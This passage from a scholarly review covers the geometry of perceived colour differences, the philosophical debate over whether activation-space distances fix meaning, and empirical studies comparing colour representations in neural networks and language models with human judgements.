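His other caveat is that Bujack and colleagues pooled the observers before the analysis. He says it isn't immediately obvious whether pooled answers could break additivity when each person's answers obey it. A simple example suggests that they could. To one observer, differences on the dark side of the middle patch look 10 per cent larger than the measured ones, and differences on the light side look 10 per cent smaller. To another observer, it is the other way round. If the darker patch differs from the middle by 5 units and the lighter one by 2.5,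 both observers choose the darker patch. If the differences are 30 and 27.5, the first observer perceives them as 33 and 24.75 and chooses the darker patch, while the second perceives them as 27 and 30.25 and chooses the lighter one. Their pooled answers are unanimous for the small differences and evenly split for the large ones, which looks like compression although neither observer compresses anything. Uncalibrated screens could have the same effect, because they display the same greys differently.

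Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory to deal with the problem of screens. They showed all 320 triads to 34 students on a calibrated monitor, but analysed only those with a middle L* of 50 or more, because the monitor could not show the darkest greys accurately. Across these triads, the proportions of people who chose each patch correlated at 0.93 with the online results, and the fitted f had nearly the same shape. A baseline model with no adjustment for perceived lightness predicted 63.0 per cent of the answers, adding g raised this to 65.1 per cent, and adding f as well raised it to 66.4 per cent. The statistical support was weaker than online, because the improvement from adding f had a p-value of 0.061, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Stark and colleagues also pooled their observers, so their experiment does not settle Brainard's second caveat.

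The models also require an assumption about errors. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the fitting method, assumes that the amount of random error is the same for large and small differences. If people judge large differences less precisely, they will make more mistakes on them even if perceived differences add up perfectly. Fechner treated equally detectable gaps between single stimuli as equal perceived gaps, and the models extend this assumption to differences between differences.

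The method does not always find compression. In simulations by Teti and colleagues, it usually recovered the right kind of curve, whether they had built in compression, additivity or the opposite of compression. They also applied it to earlier data on how steeply a textured surface appears to slant. The additive model predicted 93 per cent of the answers, and its errors were unrelated to the size of the differences. Adding f reduced the accuracy to 64 per cent. Since f can be a straight line, such a large drop probably comes from trouble with the fitting. The lack of any pattern in the additive model's errors is better evidence that perceived slants add up.

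Brainard concludes that Euclidean and Riemannian colour spaces can represent small and large differences together only approximately. Many studies of cognition use CIELAB to choose colours that are supposed to be equally far apart, and he advises researchers to check whether their conclusions still hold if the distances are wrong. He extends the warning to other perceptual and neural representations, because familiar ideas of distance and angle fail even for a system as simple as colour. One remedy he suggests is nonmetric multidimensional scaling, a form of the mapping technique that uses only the order of the dissimilarities.

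### Diminishing returns between coloured patches

Greys vary only in lightness, which might have been a special case, so Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025) repeated the test in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* along two lines at an L* of 70, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange. They chose lines likely to be shortest paths. Every straight line is a shortest path under the 1976 CIELAB formula, and these two were also nearly straight according to CIEDE2000 and to experiments in which people picked out colours of constant hue. This makes it less likely that the shortest paths are bent, but doesn't rule it out.

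The study had 755 online participants, all of whom had done significantly better than chance in the grey experiment. Each judged 60 triads, and each triad received about 120 answers. People made more mistakes as the average difference in a triad grew, even though they learned after every answer whether it was correct. Adding f improved the predictions on both the green–pink and blue–orange lines. Adding g alone improved them only on the green–pink line, which means that CIEDE2000 had spaced those colours unevenly.

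The amount of compression differed between the lines, and an f fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well. Bujack had suggested in a 2022 statement from Los Alamos National Laboratory that it might be possible to keep the usual geometry and add a function that shortens long distances. A single function of this kind would leave all colour differences in the same order, so it would not affect comparisons based only on rank. If compression varies with direction, the order can change. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 between green and pink but 0.7 between blue and orange (these numbers are invented). A green–pink pair 10 units apart then has a perceived difference of about 6.3, and a blue–orange pair 12 units apart has a perceived difference of about 5.7. The blue–orange pair looks more alike even though it is farther apart on the original scale.

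Colour can still be described geometrically without a Riemannian metric. Helmholtz had hoped to derive hue, saturation and lightness from perceived differences alone, and Schrödinger proposed definitions for all three. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (Bujack, Stark and colleagues, 2025) revises these definitions in three ways. Schrödinger treated colours on a straight line to black as having the same hue and saturation. But a light's hue can shift as it gets brighter or dimmer (the Bezold–Brücke effect), so Bujack and colleagues replace the straight line with the shortest path. They also replace the Riemannian metric with one that allows diminishing returns. Finally, they define the neutral greys as the colours closest to black on each surface of equal lightness, instead of taking them as given.

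Under these definitions, ideas such as hue and saturation do not depend on distances that add up. Applying the definitions still requires a measure of perceived difference for all of colour space, and the experiments on diminishing returns have so far covered only three lines in it.

### Midpoints and a hierarchy of geometries

All of these experiments test whether distances have the right sizes. In *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, Ennis and Zaidi (2019) ask the more basic question of whether perceived similarity supports the idea of a midpoint between two colours. They arrange geometries in a hierarchy by how much structure each one requires.

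| Geometry | What it preserves | What it allows us to say about colours |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, elliptical or hyperbolic | Lengths and angles | How large any colour difference is compared with any other |
| Affine | Straight lines, parallels and ratios along a line | That one colour is halfway between two others, or that two colour changes are parallel |
| Projective | Straight lines | That three colours lie on one line |
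| Topological | Nearness | That colours are neighbours |

Ennis and Zaidi used Varignon's theorem to test for affine structure. In any four-sided figure, the two lines joining the midpoints of opposite sides cross at the midpoint of both. For example, a figure with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 4) has side midpoints at (2, 0), (5, 3), (3, 5) and (0, 2). The line from (2, 0) to (3, 5) and the line from (5, 3) to (0, 2) both have their midpoint at (2.5, 2.5), which is the average of the four corners. This still holds if either axis is stretched, so the test doesn't assume a common unit of distance.

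Ennis and Zaidi used colours of equal brightness as the corners of a quadrilateral. Four observers saw two coloured rectangles with a third between them, and used a joystick to adjust the middle one. Among the colours equally similar to both outer ones, they had to find the most similar. After setting a midpoint for each side of the quadrilateral, they set a midpoint between each pair of opposite midpoints. If perceived colours form an affine space, these last two settings should coincide.

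They came close to coinciding in only one of the eight combinations of observer and figure. Ennis and Zaidi conclude that free judgements of similarity support a projective geometry at best. They suggest that people may treat colours as separate categories without a natural order, since someone who has never studied colour has no reason to think that white is closer to red than green is.

The same four observers then repeated the task with different instructions. They had to choose the colour that was halfway between the outer colours in both red–green and blue–yellow. This time the last two settings coincided for every observer. They also coincided for four smaller figures, and the repeated settings varied less than before. The lights and observers were the same in both experiments, so the geometry depended on how the observers compared the colours.

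The new instructions may explain much of this success. An observer who halves a red–green difference and a blue–yellow difference separately is already working with two coordinates, and Varignon's theorem holds automatically if the halving is consistent. The experiment shows that people can halve these two qualities consistently, apparently with little effort, but not that they do so when they judge similarity in everyday life. The observers could have used red–green and blue–yellow in the first experiment too, and Ennis and Zaidi infer from the results that they did not.

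An affine space of perceived colours has the same limits as the space of colour matches, but we can still use it to say that an orange is one third of the way from a red to a yellow, or that two colours changed in the same direction when the light changed. This affine structure is also compatible with diminishing returns, because setting a midpoint means making two differences equal, and equal differences stay equal when they are compressed by the same amount.

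Ennis and Zaidi also compared the midpoints with those predicted by CIELAB. For the large figures, 18 of 32 settings differed significantly from the predictions, by an average of 5.2 CIEDE2000 units. Three observers usually set their midpoints closer to grey than a straight line on the cone-based colour diagram, and the fourth set them farther away. A single formula may therefore be unable to predict everyone's midpoints. Adding any of nine coloured lights to the whole display had no appreciable effect on where the observers put the midpoints.

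### A metric measured in three dimensions

The most complete measurements of local colour differences date from September 2026. Koenderink and colleagues chose 35 reference colours spread across the range of an ordinary computer screen. Eight observers, four of them the researchers, viewed a disc surrounded by a ring of the reference colour. They changed the disc's colour in each of 14 directions until it looked notably different in quality from the ring. This criterion produced differences about ten times as large as the smallest that people can detect.

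For each reference colour, the settings outlined a region of colours that did not look notably different from it. The regions were close to ellipsoids, three-dimensional counterparts of MacAdam's ellipses. Some observers required much larger differences than others, and their typical region was up to four times as wide. But the observers agreed on where the regions were large and small, with a median rank correlation of 0.82 between observers. Koenderink and colleagues rescaled the ellipsoids to remove the differences in overall size between observers, combined them, and interpolated between the combined ellipsoids to obtain a line element for the whole range of colours.

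They then compared these regions with the ones CIEDE2000 implies. Across the 35 colours, the two sets of volumes had a rank correlation of 0.91, about as high as the 0.90 between a typical observer and the group. The main exception was the greys, whose measured regions had about three times the volume CIEDE2000 predicts. CIEDE2000 also made the regions too elongated, and their long axes were typically 27.5 degrees away from an observer's, compared with 22.4 degrees for regions based on the other seven observers. On an overall measure of mismatch, where 0 is perfect agreement, CIEDE2000 scored 0.34 and the other observers' data scored 0.24. The other observers' data fit better for all eight people.

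These measurements improve the local metric, but they cannot show whether its small distances add up to the perceived difference between a red and a blue. Koenderink and colleagues acknowledge that even moving from barely visible to notable differences may change the geometry. The range of colours they tested holds about a thousand notably different regions, while estimates for the same range based on barely visible differences run into the millions. Most of this gap comes from using a larger unit, since a unit ten times as long in each of three directions has a thousand times the volume.

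CIEDE2000 performs well in this comparison for a formula that is not strictly a metric. Its failures matter little to a dye works, which compares each batch of cloth with a standard of nearly the same colour and never has to add up distances or compare a red–green difference with a blue–yellow one. But a researcher who uses the formula to decide whether red should be farther from green than from blue has much more reason to worry about them.

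## Networks that sort colours, and the dispute over whether geometry fixes meaning

Colour scientists used distance to predict how different two colours look. In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland went further, claiming that closeness between a neural network's activation vectors captures closeness in meaning. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named this view state-space semantics and argued that it could not work. The dispute led to some of the first measurements of whether separate networks share a geometry, made on networks that sorted colours.

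### Meaning as position

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) sets out several attractions of the view. If concepts are positions in a space that people roughly share, it is easy to explain why people largely agree on which things are similar. It is also easy to explain why they recognise a word faster just after a related one, if related words are close together in that space, and why they find some members of a category more typical than others, if typical members are near the middle of the category's region.

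At first Churchland gave each axis of the space its own meaning. Townsend's philosophy thesis *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), which repeats and extends much of this work, reproduces a 1989 diagram of Churchland's in which each axis of a colour space stands for a range of wavelengths. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that we can use such a space to compare two people's concepts only if both people have the same space, which requires that their axes already stand for the same properties. But whether they do is itself a question about sameness of meaning, so the theory assumes what it should explain. Fodor and Lepore call this "the old semantic identity problem back again" in a passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote.

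Laakso and Cottrell replied that if closeness captures meaning, two networks represent a set of inputs in the same way when the inputs lie at the same relative distances in both, even if the networks' axes differ in number and in what they stand for. They measured this with an early form of RSA, correlating the Euclidean distances between inputs in one network with those in the other.

Churchland adopted this relational view and gave special weight to prototypes. A prototype is the average of a network's activation vectors for one category. For example, in a face-recognition network that Cottrell helped build, Churchland took the point midway between the male and female prototypes to represent a face of ambiguous gender.

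### Five colours and four encodings

Laakso and Cottrell started with 627 readings from a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures how strongly a surface reflects each wavelength of light. They kept 12 values from each reading and trained networks to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had a hidden layer of three units between its input layer and an output layer with one unit per colour.

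They prepared the inputs in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species.

| Encoding | Input units | What the units receive |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each value, written as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each value, as a bump of activity spread over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The three digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627 |

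The sequential encoding contains no wavelengths. A network can still learn from it because the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. But the encoding distorts that order. Sample 459 becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) and sample 460 becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), so they are about 0.91 apart, while samples 458 and 459 are only 0.1 apart.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. Among networks with the same encoding, the distances between hidden-layer activations correlated at more than 0.87. Across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, the correlations were still above 0.8. Correlations between networks with the sequential encoding and the rest were somewhat lower.

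The agreement across encodings is less impressive than it sounds, because the distances between samples in two of them, the real and Gaussian encodings, already correlated at nearly 1 before any training. Laakso and Cottrell had expected these encodings to disagree, because greens and other colours were jumbled together in tree diagrams of the inputs. Networks that start from the same geometry and learn the same task may well finish with the same geometry, so this pair tells us little about creatures with different senses. The binary encoding is a better test. Its distances correlated with those of the other two at only about 0.6, and training raised the agreement to more than 0.8. The sequential encoding is the hardest test, because it was almost uncorrelated with the others, and it produced the weakest agreement.

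### Changing the number of hidden units

A second experiment shows that the networks learned to rearrange the colours rather than copy their inputs, and did so in nearly the same way whether they had three hidden units or ten. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with 1 to 10 hidden units on a fuller version of the real encoding, with all 61 values from each reading, and on a variation of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, hidden layers of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another for each encoding, but their correlation with the input patterns averaged only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

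They also trained ten more networks for each encoding, all with five hidden units but different starting weights. The correlations among these networks averaged 0.929 for one encoding and 0.944 for the other. An enlarged version of the study was published in 2000, and Townsend later repeated all its experiments with similar results.

These figures answer one part of the 1992 objection, because computing them doesn't require matching the networks' axes. But the correlation between networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential encoding fell to about 0.3, even though both kinds had learned the same five colour categories. Laakso and Cottrell thought the likely cause was shorter training, since this time they stopped training a network after 50 rounds without improvement. If they were right, agreement between networks with different encodings depends on training length as well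 as on what the networks learn to do.

### From identity to similarity

In 1998, Churchland welcomed the colour experiments as a decisive answer to his critics. No two people's brains have exactly the same wiring or history, so he no longer required their concepts to have identical content, only similar content, and distances between activations seemed to measure that similarity.

He also proposed a measure of his own. Join a network's prototypes with straight lines, and they form the corners of a solid, possibly in many dimensions. To compare two networks, match the edges of their solids. If an edge has length AB in one network and A′B′ in the other, then

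similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′).

The average covers all the edges, and a further factor removes any difference in overall size. A serious weakness of the formula is that it gives a high score whenever all the edges have roughly the same length. Suppose three prototypes form a triangle with sides of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 in one network, and corresponding sides of 1.1, 1 and 0.9 in the other. The closest pair in one network is the most distant pair in the other, and the two sets of distances correlate at −1, but Churchland's formula still gives a similarity of about 0.93.

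Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected to the appeal to similarity itself. They argued that a theory of meaning has to give the conditions under which a sentence is true, and that similarity of meaning is not enough for this. Being in a coma is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Similarity also fails to explain what people do. A cheap imitation is made to resemble a diamond, but a person who wants a diamond does not want the imitation. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which one.

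Much of this doesn't matter to a researcher who wants only a graded comparison of two networks and isn't defending a theory of truth. The remark about respects still applies, because a distance combines every respect in which two inputs differ into a single number.

Fodor and Lepore mainly objected that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, each axis measures the activity of one neuron or artificial unit. In a semantic space, each axis measures the degree to which something has a property, such as hardness or weight. The colour experiments compared neural spaces. Fodor and Lepore saw no reason to assume that when neural spaces match, semantic spaces match too, and thought Churchland had given no argument for this.

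They illustrated the difficulty with the concept of a rock. One person's semantic space has only three axes: hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. Another person's has a fourth axis for animacy, and this person believes rocks are more animate than turtles. Both people put rocks in the same place on the three shared axes, but it would be odd to say they have the same concept of a rock.

This example is more effective against Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can be matched with a slice of a larger one than against correlating distances. The second person's belief about animacy changes how far rocks are from turtles, hammers and everything else in the full four-dimensional space, so a comparison that included enough of these things would show the difference. But there is no principle for deciding whether a correlation of 0.9 or 0.7 is high enough for two people to share a concept.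 Fodor and Lepore ask whether two people share a concept of Nebraska if one of them thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara.

### The same geometry with different contents

A further objection is more damaging because it applies even if the two geometries match perfectly. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* attributes it to Fodor and Lepore and illustrates it with dogs. One person represents animals by size and speed, and places dogs at small and medium on those dimensions. Another uses usefulness and furriness, and gives dogs the same two values. Dogs have the same position in both spaces, although the two people are thinking about different properties.

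If every other animal also has the same pair of scores in both spaces, all the distances agree and their correlation is exactly 1. Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids the 1992 objection by ignoring what the axes stand for, which is also why it cannot detect the difference between the two spaces.

A supporter of Churchland can reply that such a coincidence is unlikely for more than a handful of animals, because the more inputs a researcher compares, the harder it is for unrelated properties to produce the same distances. This is a good reason to use large and varied sets of inputs. But the force of the objection then depends on how the inputs were chosen, and experimenters have since built image sets in which unrelated properties are correlated.

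### Vehicle and content

Fodor and Lepore accused Churchland of confusing what philosophers call vehicle and content. A vehicle is the thing inside a system that does the representing, such as an activation vector. Its content is what it represents, such as the colour red. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction to these terms for interpretability researchers, notes that the field uses "feature" for both, so the word can mean a curve detector inside a network or the curve in the picture. Finding out which contents a network represents is a different task from finding out which of its parts carry them, and may require different methods.

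In the colour networks, the vehicle for a red sample is a list of three activations. Laakso and Cottrell correlated the distances between vehicles, and nobody in the dispute denied that researchers could measure these distances. The disagreement was about what gives a vehicle its content. Churchland said it was the vehicle's position among the other vehicles. Fodor and Lepore pointed out that the axes of a semantic space also need content, which cannot come from positions in that same space. As they read him, Churchland had come to say that causes supply this content, so that an axis stands for redness because red things affect it. They asked why dogs couldn't then give the concept of a dog its content in the same way, without any geometry.

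The colour experiments depend on causes of this kind. Laakso and Cottrell state that their method needs labelled points, so a researcher must know which sample produced each activation vector. Without the labels, the distances alone may not show which point is which. If the five colours were evenly spaced around a circle, we could move every label one place round, so that red took yellow's position, yellow took green's and so on, and each pair of colours would still be as far apart as before. The distances would therefore not determine which point is red.

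Churchland thought there would usually be only one way to match two structures, and less symmetrical sets of inputs give him some support. Townsend describes a 2012 study of brain scans in which Raizada and Connolly removed the labels from one person's pattern of similarities among eight categories of stimulus. They tried all 40,320 possible labellings and chose the one that best matched other people's labelled patterns. This correctly identified 44 of 48 categories across six people. Relations between vehicles can therefore carry enough information to identify what a person was looking at, provided that someone else's vehicles already have labels. The study does not show that these relations give the vehicles their content.

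### Colour networks agree, but small face networks do not

Townsend tested Churchland's view on many more networks. For the colour tests, Townsend trained 660 networks, each with between 2 and 25 hidden units, on reflectance readings from Munsell's colour samples, including the 627 samples used in the original study. Some networks sorted the samples by hue, others by lightness and others by chroma.

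Networks with the same task and data had very similar geometries. Correlations based on all the samples averaged between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the task and data set. When Townsend used only the distances between prototypes, the averages were between 0.92 and 0.98. Networks with different tasks had much less similar geometries, even though they received the same inputs. The average correlation between hue networks and lightness networks, for instance, was 0.17 on one data set and 0.07 on the other. This supports Churchland, because it shows that the shared geometry reflects what the networks learned to do and not just the light they received.

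Townsend also compared the prototypes with an outside standard, which Laakso and Cottrell had not done numerically. The standard places hues evenly around a circle, and lightness and chroma each along a straight line. Distances between prototypes correlated with distances in the standard at 0.89 to 0.97. This is a fairly easy test for the five-hue networks, because five evenly spaced points on a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for all other pairs. Some of the order was also already present in the light. When Townsend averaged the raw inputs for each category, the distances between these averages correlated with the distances between hidden-layer prototypes at 0.76 to 0.88.

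The face networks had to name the person in a photograph. One data set had eight photographs of each of 10 people, and the other had 11 photographs of each of 15 people. The networks were correct on nearly all the training photographs and on between 91 and 99 per cent of new ones, but their geometries depended heavily on the size of the hidden layer.

| Average correlation between networks | 10 people | 15 people |
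|---|---|---|
| 80 hidden units, all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 80 hidden units, prototypes only | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 hidden units, all photographs | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 25 hidden units, prototypes only | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The small networks correlate well on Laakso and Cottrell's original measure, but they show almost no agreement in which people they place close together. The correlation can be high despite this because the measure combines distances between photographs of the same person with distances between photographs of different people. All the networks place photographs of the same person close together, and this alone produces a high correlation.

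In a rough calculation, two networks that arrange people's faces in completely unrelated ways still have distances that correlate at about 0.82. The calculation assumes eight photographs of each of 10 people, so 280 of the 3,160 pairs show the same person. The distance is zero for those pairs, and the distances between different people average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Churchland's formula does even worse, as one might expect from the triangle. It gave the prototypes of the small face networks average similarities of 0.94 and 0.93.

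The original colour experiments have the same weakness. They used all 627 samples, so the correlations could have been high just because every network separated the five colours. Townsend's results for colour prototypes largely remove this doubt, at least for networks trained on the reflectance readings themselves.

The small face networks are a problem for Churchland. Two of them can give the same name to nearly every photograph while arranging the people in unrelated ways. If a prototype's content depended on its position relative to other prototypes, the two networks would have different contents for the same person, even though they respond to that person's photographs in the same way. Townsend suggests that these networks may have been too small to encode relations that the training did not require. That may explain why the relations are missing, but the networks named people accurately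 without them.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that a cluster of activation vectors gets its content from the category it leads the network to choose, and that its distances from other clusters are irrelevant. Townsend thinks the colour results contradict this. They do show that Shea's account leaves out a regular and striking property of the colour networks, but its regularity is not enough to establish that it gives the clusters their content. A colour network only has to output the right category, and Townsend accepts that the network does not explicitly use information about how the categories are related. Shea's account also fits the small face networks better than Churchland's does.

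It is unclear whether the arrangement shared by the large face networks has anything to do with how people see faces. Townsend looked at which people one of these networks placed closest together and farthest apart, but could not say whether human observers would agree, because nobody had asked them.

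## Colour similarity inside later vision and language models

Unlike the small colour networks, networks trained to recognise objects, match pictures with captions or predict words are not explicitly required to separate colours. If they still arrange colours as people do, that is stronger evidence that activation distance follows concept similarity. Some researchers have measured the distances directly, while others have trained a new classifier on the activations, which can find order that is not visible in the distances.

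### Colour categories in networks trained on photographs

De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, used a method from research on pigeons to test whether object recognition alone can produce colour categories. They took ResNet-18, which had been trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and replaced its output layer with a new classifier. They froze the rest of the network and trained the classifier to sort pictures of coloured words into four to nine classes, each defined by a narrow band of hues. They then tested hues from the whole colour circle and noted where the output changed from one class to the next.

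They repeated this many times, each time moving the training bands a little further round the circle. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders between classes should have moved with the bands. Most borders instead stayed at about seven fixed places. The results overlapped by 74 per cent with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48 per cent with a simulation of moving borders. Ten people who matched colours to one of seven discs placed the borders in largely the same places, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a very broad green. A network with the same design and training images, but trained to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, did not divide the hues in a human-like way.

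*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) used an odd-one-out task to estimate how much language contributes to colour categories. A classifier received a frozen network's activations for four pictures of the same shape and learned to pick the one with a different colour. It was then given two pictures in a test colour and two showing the best examples of two categories, such as red and orange. If the classifier picked the red picture as the odd one, the test colour counted as orange in that trial. Akbarinia ran all 28 pairings of eight categories and compared the results with the colour names people gave to 209 Munsell samples.

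Guessing among eight categories would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A stronger baseline assigns each sample to the category whose best example is nearest in RGB, the red, green and blue values that the networks receive as input. It matched 68 per cent of the human data. The two ImageNet networks matched at most 76 per cent, and one, a ResNet-50, equalled the baseline. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, matched 89 per cent using its image layers and 95 per cent when Akbarinia used its text side to choose among the colour names.

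Akbarinia puts the vision-only share at about 80 per cent, but most of that was already available from the pixel values. However, the networks' accuracy hardly changed when Akbarinia counted only high-confidence answers, while the baseline's fell to about a third. CLIP also learned from different images, so captions may not explain all of its advantage.

Another 24 networks shared one design and one set of images but had learned different tasks. Their best scores ranged from 16 to 82 per cent. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes did well, while those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as finding edges stayed near chance. The result for scenes seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, perhaps because that experiment's scene task required only a two-way choice.

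### Distances between colours without a classifier

A trained classifier can ignore any activity that does not help it classify. Suppose one unit produces 0 for red, 1 for orange and 4 for blue, and a second unit produces 0, 30 and 5 for the same colours. The distance between the activations for red and orange is then about 30, while the distance between those for red and blue is only 6.4. A classifier that gives the second unit no weight still places red closer to orange than to blue. A classifier can therefore produce human-like colour categories even when the distances between activations are nothing like human similarity judgements.

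In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine similarity of activation vectors for plain blocks of colour. They compared these similarities with distances in a newer colour space with the same aim as CIELAB. They also showed 100 people two blocks at a time, each made of two coloured tiles, and asked which block had the more similar tiles. For comparison, they included a wavelet model, a fixed set of filters that record colour and texture.

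| Source of the similarities | Rank correlation with the colour space | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Object-recognition ResNet | 0.50 | 56.5% |
| Object-recognition vision transformer | 0.42 | 46.5% |
| Network trained to copy artistic styles | 0.75 | 66% |
| Wavelet model | 0.95 | 71% |
| The colour space itself | – | 73% |

The human comparison is biased against the ResNet, because Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of the 200 tile pairs for the strong disagreement between the ResNet and the wavelet model. When the models agreed on at least one of the two pairs in a comparison, the ResNet matched the majority 71.1 per cent of the time. When they disagreed on both, it matched 40.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The correlations with the colour space do not have this bias, and they show that object recognition preserves the order of colour differences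 only loosely.

Results for hue are more orderly in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each of 100 hues in three such models. They averaged the activations for images of a hue, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. Cosine similarity fell steadily as the separation between two hues increased to about 90 degrees on the colour circle. Beyond that, it reached a minimum and rose again, so it could not rank distant hues by their separation. The three models' similarity matrices correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.98, but these correlations don't show whether the matrices match human judgements.

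The greens also bunched together, and Savietto and colleagues suggest that language categories cause this. However, they spaced their hues evenly on HSV, a simple rearrangement of RGB in which equal steps do not look equally different. The observers in the earlier categorisation experiment had their broadest category in the green part of the same hue circle, so a model that copied human judgements perfectly might bunch the greens too.

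### Colour words in text-only models

Text-only models are trained without images, so any colour geometry in them must come from how people write. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how three language models represent 18 English colour terms with the terms' positions in CIELAB. Fifty-one speakers had named 330 Munsell samples, and Abdou and colleagues placed "red", for example, at the average CIELAB position of the samples called "red". To represent a term in a model, they averaged its activation vectors over many sentences.

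They compared the two sets of similarities using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two lists put a pair of items in the same order. For BERT, the best layer scored 0.26 with sentences from the web and 0.24 with sentences built from templates. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.26 means that the two lists agreed on the order of about 63 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the agreement.

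The baseline scores make this less impressive. FastText, which gives every word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, scored 0.23. BERT's average across layers was only 0.19 or 0.20, so its small lead over FastText depends on picking the best layer. Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from the models' vectors to CIELAB, which did much better than the same map trained on shuffled colours. As with the image networks, a trained readout recovered much more of the colour structure than the raw similarities did.

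*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) uses a harder test than eighteen common colour words: 953,522 colours with names invented by internet users. The models' representations of these names generally matched colour space poorly, and the match was worse for more subjective names. FastText was again a strong competitor to the language models.

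In October 2026, the same researchers, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, compared six newer models with CIELAB, layer by layer, using a nonlinear form of CKA (*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*). For samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models had peak scores between 0.20 and 0.26 and final-layer scores between 0.08 and 0.17. In three of the five, the peak was always at layer 0, which holds the vectors for pieces of words before the model combines them with their context. The best match in those three models therefore came from vectors similar to fastText's fixed word vectors, and later processing made the match worse.

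Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues conclude that explicit colour categories preserve perceptual structure. Shared words could explain part of the difference more simply. "Dark green" and "light green" both contain "green", so their averaged vectors will be similar even if the model has learned nothing about how green relates to blue.

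They also trained classifiers on the activations, and one distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B. They argue that accuracy rises and falls with the match to CIELAB across layers, but only 12.5 per cent of their 120 correlations between such measures were statistically significant, and about 5 per cent would be expected to be significant by chance.

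Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a much clearer arrangement at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same models. When they plotted the directions in which the activations varied most, colours formed a bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. The two results are compatible because the inputs differed. Bhalla and colleagues used a template in which little changed except the colour, so colour caused most of the variation. With free descriptions such as "olive oil", the distance between activations also reflects the words' other associations. The bowl plots also leave out most of the layer's dimensions, whereas a distance computed from the full activations includes them.

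### Ratings and choices are behaviour

Marjieh and colleagues, and separately Kawakita and colleagues, asked language models to rate how similar pairs of colours are. These ratings are outputs, and they can match human ratings even if the model's activations for similar colours are far apart. People have written a great deal about which colours are alike, and a model can reproduce those judgements through many different internal computations.

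In the 2023 experiment with invented names, Loyola and colleagues not only measured distances but also gave the models pairs of colour names and asked for the missing comparative, such as "darker" or "lighter". The models did well even on highly subjective names, although the distances between their vectors matched colour space poorly.

Distances can also help predict behaviour. Savietto and colleagues showed their vision-language models 4 to 12 coloured squares and asked which was most similar to a target. Cosine similarity between hue vectors predicted 70 to 75 per cent of the answers, barely more than distance on the HSV circle did. It predicted confidence better, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.84 with the margin by which the chosen answer won, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for HSV distance.

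### Which results depend on CIELAB's large distances

The language-model studies use the CIELAB colour space to measure large colour differences, for which it is least reliable. Even the newer colour space used by Nadler and colleagues matched the human majority's judgement in only 73 per cent of comparisons, although people disagreed unusually often about these comparisons.

Abdou and colleagues tried to allow for this by converting each distance d into a similarity of exp(−0.001d²). Distances of 10, 50 and 100 become about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.00005, so all very distant colours count as almost completely different. But the conversion doesn't affect the score, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the pairs, which stays the same. Diminishing returns would not affect the score either, except where their strength varies with direction.

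If we trust CIELAB only for which colours are close together, we can still conclude that the older text models put colour words into roughly the right groups. Abdou and colleagues report that violet was near purple, lavender and pink in both BERT and CIELAB, but that the order within such groups did not match consistently. The low CKA scores in the 2026 study are harder to interpret, because CKA uses the sizes of distances and some of the mismatch may come from CIELAB. The decline in those scores with depth is more reliable, because every layer is compared with the same CIELAB distances.

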